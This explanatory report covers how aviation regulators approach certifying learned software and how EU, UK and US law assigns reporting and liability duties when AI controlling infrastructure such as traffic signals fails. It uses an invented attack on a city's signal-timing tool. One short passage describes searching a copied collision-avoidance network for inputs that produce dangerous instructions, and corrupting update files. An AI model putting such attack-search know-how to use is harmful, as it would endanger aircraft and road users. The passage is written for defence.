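Pilots and manufacturers disagree about how well people must understand how learned software works. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people can't follow their inputs and decisions, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford, who describes how the manufacturer Collins Aerospace approached the FAA, argues that engineers should verify what a feature does and how it affects safety, whatever kind of software it uses. His argument is convincing for functions that can be tested thoroughly. The pilots have the stronger case at Level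 A, because testing behaviour alone can't show that the software is safe enough within three billion hours.

### What already has approval?

In aviation, AI has made the most progress where an error is unlikely to cause a crash. Military Aerospace's *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* reports that airlines use it to plan schedules and routes, predict which parts need maintenance and look for damage in photographs. People still make the decisions, and most of these tools do not run on the aircraft.

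Airport security has gone further. SeeTrue (2026) announced in January that its software for finding prohibited items in scanned bags had received European certification for use with two types of scanner. It supports screening in which staff look at an image only after the software raises an alarm. This speeds up the queue, but nobody sees the image of a bag that the software wrongly clears. The company says the software passed the full European test process, but the announcement doesn't give the share of prohibited items that it misses.

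Air traffic services already use AI for planning, for example in the FAA's route tool SMART. If SMART makes a poor choice, flights may burn more fuel or arrive late, but controllers still keep the aircraft apart. EASA says the industry is exploring AI assistance for controllers.

A system from the Swiss company Daedalean that uses cameras to spot other aircraft may be the most advanced candidate for the cockpit. AIN (2025) reports that the FAA and EASA were reviewing versions for aeroplanes and helicopters together, both aimed at Level C. In October 2025, AOPA, the American association of private pilots and aircraft owners, reported that no regulator had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. Another early candidate, according to Dubois in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, is a warning that an aircraft may run off the end of the runway.

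Collins began with an even lower-risk function, a learned component that calculates the best cruising altitude. A mistake would normally waste fuel, and the crew and controllers would still have to agree to any change of altitude. Engineers at Airbus Helicopters and elsewhere have worked on estimating a helicopter's weight in flight, and *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) covers moving a learned model for this task onto the aircraft.

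Drones are likely to be early users of ACAS X. Vigilant Aerospace has flown a system that uses ACAS X algorithms and steers around other aircraft automatically, according to Military Aerospace's *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system*. The system runs on one small computer, so the memory shortage in airliners evidently doesn't affect every version of ACAS X.

A highly automated aircraft does not have to use learned software. Brazil has certified an Embraer airliner that controls its own pitch and bank during take-off, and AVweb's *Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification* does not describe the software as AI. American rules are written for take-offs flown by a pilot, so the FAA proposed special conditions, which are extra requirements for one design. The FAA could approve an early learned system in the same way before general rules exist.

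### An attacker chooses the input

All of these rates assume that dangerous situations arise by chance. If a network gives a dangerous instruction for one input in a billion, an aircraft that makes one decision a second would meet that input about once in 32 years of continuous flying. But the networks for turns take about 20 microseconds per decision on an ordinary workstation processor. Someone with a copy of a similar network could try a billion inputs in under six hours, although they would still have to make an aircraft's sensors report the dangerous one.

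Checking every entry, as Christensen and colleagues did, is a much better defence against this kind of search than three billion hours of flying, because it leaves no wrong answers in the table to find. Checking the table doesn't help if the input is false, as it apparently was for the crews near Washington in March 2025, because even a perfect collision-avoidance system would order pilots to avoid an aircraft that isn't there.

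The proof also depends on the files staying intact. If somebody removed the list of mistakes for climbs and descents, about 810,000 wrong instructions would return. Random faults would almost never remove the list from a whole fleet at once, but a corrupted update could.

In the EU, rules known as Part-IS separately require aviation organisations to protect their information systems. The rules have applied to airport operators and to companies that design and build aircraft since October 2025, and to airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic service providers since February 2026. An organisation must identify the systems whose compromise could endanger flights, assess and reduce the risks, and prepare to detect attacks and recover from them. It must report serious incidents to its authority within 72 hours. Part-IS applies whether or not a system contains AI, so it can cover a supplier's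 training data and model updates if tampering with them could affect safety.

The United States divides the same duty among several bodies. In 2023 the Transportation Security Administration told airports and airlines to separate their networks, control access, watch for intruders and install security updates. The FAA protects its own air traffic systems under the law that covers federal agencies. It has long used special conditions to require that aircraft be protected against deliberate electronic interference, and in August 2024 it proposed making this a general requirement. EASA added such a requirement to its standards for large aeroplanes in 2020.

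These duties and the AI standards do not yet fit together well. The first issue of ARP6983 omits information security, and the European side of the committee approved a group on the subject only in July 2025. EASA lists Part-IS among the regulations its AI rulemaking concerns. Until that work is finished, a manufacturer could meet every objective in the joint standard without considering who might tamper with the training data, and the regulator would have to look in a separate security assessment for evidence that it had done so.

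## What does the law demand of operators, and who answers for a failure?

A city can let software time its traffic lights without a certificate like the one an aircraft needs. The law instead places duties on the organisations behind the software, and the weight of those duties can depend on whether a ministry has put the city on a list.

Suppose that one morning in March 2027, someone feeds false detector readings to the AI tool that times a European city's traffic signals, and the tool gives the main roads too little green time. The conflict monitors still stop crossing roads from getting a green light at the same time, but ambulances arrive late, and a van badly injures a cyclist in the resulting jam before staff switch to fixed timing. An AI supplier runs the tool on a cloud provider's servers, and a telecom carrier links those servers to the roadside cabinets.

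### Who has to report it?

NIS2 is the EU's main cybersecurity directive, which member states had to put into national law by October 2024. The organisations it covers must manage the risks to their networks and report significant incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of discovering an incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

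| Party | Does NIS2 cover it? | Must it report this incident? |
|---|---|---|
| City | Perhaps, as a road authority that controls traffic | Yes, if covered |
| AI supplier | Probably, because it runs the tool as an online service, unless it is a small company | Probably, if covered |
| Cloud provider | Yes | No, because its servers worked normally |
| Telecom carrier | Yes, whatever its size | No, because it delivered the false readings correctly |

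NIS2 may not cover the city, because it excludes public bodies for which traffic management is a non-essential part of their work. A city also runs schools and parks, so its lawyers could argue that the exception applies. Each country decides whether to extend NIS2 to local government in general.

If the supplier had instead sold the tool as software for the city's own servers, the Cyber Resilience Act would apply. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. But if someone tampers with a detector, its false readings may not involve a flaw in the software.

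The city may therefore have to explain an incident when the evidence is stored on other companies' computers. It needs a contract that guarantees quick access to the tool's logs, because 72 hours is too short to negotiate for them.

For the most important organisations, countries must allow fines of at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country can decide whether regulators may fine public bodies.

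### The list that makes software high-risk

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive mainly concerns floods, accidents, sabotage and other threats outside cybersecurity. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify organisations whose failure would seriously disrupt essential services, and then a month to notify them. Each organisation has nine months from that notice to assess its risks. Its other duties, such as taking protective measures and reporting disruptions within 24 hours, start ten months after the notice. A city notified on 17 August 2026 would have to meet these duties from mid-June 2027, three months after the invented attack.

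The directive would do little about a manipulated traffic tool anyway, because it leaves cybersecurity to NIS2. It also exempts cloud providers and telecom carriers from most of its duties. But the list of critical entities matters for the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including its use as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

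Under draft guidelines from May 2026, such a system is high-risk only if the organisation using it is on its country's list, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. If two cities ran the same tool and only one was listed, only that city would be using high-risk AI. Operators don't have to tell suppliers they are listed, although they can demand compliance in their purchasing documents. A supplier with 20 cities as customers will probably build one compliant version if a few of them insist, which would help the others too.

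A listed city and its supplier could still disagree about whether the tool is a safety component. The European Commission gives AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as an example of a high-risk system, while a platform that only analyses traffic flow is not one. However, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation or automation, unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

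The supplier could argue that its tool only shortens queues and that the conflict monitor handles safety. The best reply is to point to the late ambulances. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out before the amendment became law, so the final guidelines need to address this argument.

A tool that predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline is not high-risk if the existing safety systems work independently of it, so an operator can reduce both the danger and the paperwork by installing a separate safety device. AI used only for cybersecurity is not high-risk either. That is reasonable for a tool that raises alarms, but less so for one that can cut a pump's connection when it detects a possible intruder.

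### What applies, and when?

The July regulation postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts (originally 2 August 2027) |
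| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

From December 2027, the supplier of a new high-risk traffic system must manage its risks, document it and make it resistant to manipulated data. For infrastructure uses, the supplier checks its own compliance, with no outside inspector. The city must assign trained people to oversee the system, and it must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. None of these duties would apply to the attack in March 2027, because they start nine months later.

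The city would have until August 2030 to make its existing tool comply, unless the supplier significantly changed the design first. A private water company could keep an older system indefinitely on the same condition. According to the European Union, the exemption also covers units of the same model sold after the deadline, if the design hasn't changed. This spares owners the cost of reassessing working equipment, but AI designed before the rules applied could control water pressure for decades.

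The Act will also require suppliers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Disruption to critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible, so a traffic jam that clears by noon would not. The cyclist's injury could still require a report if it was serious enough and the AI system led to it, even indirectly.

A city that adapts a supplier's general-purpose AI system to control signals may take on the supplier's legal duties. The July regulation requires the original supplier to hand over technical documents, explain known failures and give access for testing. But the supplier owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If the terms of use include such a ban, the city could have the legal duties without the information it needs to meet them.

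For aviation products, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, which gives it some freedom to fit them to aircraft. Makers of these products do not owe the Act's high-risk duties directly. The July regulation extended this arrangement to seven more articles of the EU's aviation law. Part-IS already covers information security in aviation. The EU has now moved machinery, which includes many pumps, to a similar arrangement, and the AI requirements for machinery must apply by 2 August 2028.

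### Who pays for the harm?

The cyclist's best claim may be against the AI supplier. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, even when customers use it online. The cyclist would have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not negligence. The supplier could not exclude this liability by contract, or avoid it because a hacker also helped cause the harm. If the tool went on the market before that date, the cyclist would have to rely on rules from 1985, which were not written with software in mind.

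The carrier is probably safe from such a claim, because the directive does not treat internet access as part of a product. Drivers who lost only time or earnings in the jam can't use the directive, because it compensates individuals for injury, damage to private property and lost data. The city would have to recover its own costs under its contracts.

Those contracts often entitle the city to little compensation. Large cloud providers' standard terms typically limit liability to what the customer paid over the previous year and compensate for downtime with credits on later bills. Suppose the city pays €200,000 a year for cloud services and gets a 30 percent credit for any month with less than 99 percent availability. A ten-hour outage in a 30-day month reduces availability to 98.6 percent, so the city gets €5,000 off a later bill. Even if it successfully sued for more, it could recover at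 most €200,000. If the outage cost the city and its residents €5 million, they would bear at least 96 percent of the loss.

Cloud providers limit compensation because one fault can affect thousands of customers at once, and promising full compensation would force them to charge everyone much more. A city can negotiate a higher limit or buy insurance, but insurers also face many claims at once, and many policies exclude war. For traffic signals, storing timings at the roadside may be a cheaper protection than either.

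### Britain regulates the data centre before the traffic lights

When British data centres became critical national infrastructure in September 2024, they gained a dedicated team of senior officials and help in emergencies, according to Infosecurity Europe's *Cybersecurity Implications of Data Centres as Critical National Infrastructure*. The designation did not by itself create legal security duties.

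The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organisations to report incidents within 24 and 72 hours, as under NIS2. The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes to the Bill on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to take it up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Organisations would also have to report serious intrusions that had not yet disrupted any service, which could reveal an attacker preparing for a later crisis. Data centres and digital service providers would have to notify customers whom an incident had probably harmed.

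According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the Bill would cover data centres with a capacity of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW if a company uses the centre only for itself, and the telecoms regulator Ofcom would oversee them. Capacity is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what depends on a data centre. The threshold would exclude a 0.9 MW centre that ran a city's signals but include a larger one that stored only personal photos.

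The threshold for road authorities is much higher. The 2018 regulations that the Bill amends cover a road authority only if vehicles travel more than 50 billion miles a year on its roads or the government designates it individually. All of London's roads carry less than half that traffic. In the invented incident, a British city might not have to report under these regulations, even though they covered the cloud provider.

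Ministers could order regulated organisations to take specific measures against a threat to national security, such as separating parts of a network, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, wanted to add a "kill switch" for AI that malfunctions or is used as a weapon. The government resisted, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". In October it proposed its own amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, but later regulations will have to supply the details.

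### American duties depend on the sector

In the United States, large power companies must follow binding cybersecurity standards, and the Transportation Security Administration sets requirements for major pipelines, airports and airlines. Water systems are less strictly regulated. Those serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including cyber risks, every five years. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to state inspections of water systems, but withdrew the plan after several states and industry groups sued. City traffic signals have no comparable federal rules.

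Congress passed a general reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), in 2022. Once a final rule takes effect, the law will require organisations to report a significant incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for that rule and set May 2026 as its new target. Its 2024 proposal would cover local governments with at least 50,000 residents, so a small town would not have to report an attack on its signals.

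On AI, operators mainly have voluntary guidance, such as that issued by CISA and its partners in December 2025. The federal government has also started a public-private clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, which uses AI to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure faster. Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reported in August that the clearinghouse's terms were still unsettled. Even if a repair is ready sooner, a utility would have to wait until its next planned shutdown to apply it.

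### Should AI be a critical infrastructure sector?

The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but neither AI nor data centres are among them. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that, as a result, no federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to data centres or leading the response to an attack.

In August 2026 an advocacy group went further. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) calls on the president to designate the whole AI sector. It uses a test that CISA proposed, with four conditions:

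- The sector provides common functions to the economy, government or society.
- Disrupting it would do debilitating harm.
- Existing arrangements do not manage its sector-wide risks adequately.
- Closer coordination would help.

The group's best argument is that a handful of companies build the models that many other products depend on, so one flaw could spread to hospitals, banks and utilities. No company could defend against that alone. A designation would give the sector a lead agency, a way to share information about threats and a map of its most important assets. CyberScoop reports that the group wants CISA to lead on cyber threats.

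Its evidence for debilitating harm is weaker. For example, it cites a 2024 survey in which 51 percent of state and local government employees used AI at least several times a week. Frequent use does not prove dependence, because officials can still do tasks such as writing letters if they lose a chatbot for a day. The Gulf strikes are better evidence, but they mostly show what happens when cloud services fail, whether or not those services use AI.

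The proposed sector is also very broad. Americans for Responsible Innovation includes model developers, data centres, chip factories and the platforms that deliver AI to customers, as well as the communications that link AI data centres and the power stations on their sites. The communications and energy sectors already have lead agencies. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments also play large roles in AI policy, so choosing a lead agency could be difficult. CISA already leads for information technology and communications, which makes it a natural choice but also makes it less clear what a new sector would add. Supporters can reply that the existing arrangements were not designed for attacks such as corrupting a model's training data.

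The designation itself would not impose security standards, so cost is a weaker objection to it than to the binding minimum standards that the group wants Congress to authorise. If meeting those standards cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it, while one with $50 million would spend 10 percent. The standards could therefore protect the largest AI companies from competitors, and those companies could also spare the most staff to help shape the rules. Exempting small suppliers would reduce this problem, but it could also exempt the company that supplies a city's traffic software.

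Designating only data centres as critical infrastructure would be simpler than designating the whole AI sector. Grant Geyer supports this in CyberScoop's *Why data centers now belong on the critical infrastructure list*. His company, Claroty, sells security for industrial equipment and could gain from such a policy, but he is right that an attack on cooling or power can stop a data centre. The case for data centres is also stronger, because recent failures have shown the effects of losing them and officials can easily identify the buildings. However, designating only data centres would not deal with a flaw that spreads through a widely used model.

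### Dependencies that no single operator sees

Thirty cities might buy traffic software from one supplier that runs it all in one cloud region. NIS2 requires each city it covers to consider the weaknesses of its direct suppliers, so a city could examine the software company without asking about the cloud region. A city that did ask would learn only about its own dependence, and nobody is required to work out that all 30 could lose signal control at once.

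Financial regulators have a partial solution. Under an EU law called DORA, banks and other financial companies must keep registers of their technology contracts and report them to supervisors. The supervisors combined these registers and in November 2025 named 19 suppliers, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, as critical to the financial system. They can now examine those suppliers directly. Traffic and water authorities could compile a similar register using a fairly short form, though the combined register would be valuable to an attacker.

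The British Bill would let regulators designate suppliers as critical if their failure could significantly disrupt the economy or daily life, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*. Regulators would still have to find out which organisations depend on which suppliers. The Commons voted 255 to 77 against a related proposal to make the government publish a strategy on reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

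Regulators know about small utilities but often exempt them. NIS2 generally excludes organisations with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, unless they are critical for a special reason, such as being a country's only provider of a service. This spares small utilities from rules they would struggle to follow, but their customers need safe water as much as those of large utilities.

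Removing the exemption would not give small operators the staff to monitor their networks. Keeping one person on watch at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or almost five people working 35 hours each, before holidays and illness. A water company with 12 employees can't spare that many. If 20 such companies shared a monitoring centre with ten staff, each would pay for half a person. But they would all depend on that centre, so each would still need someone who could run the pumps by hand.
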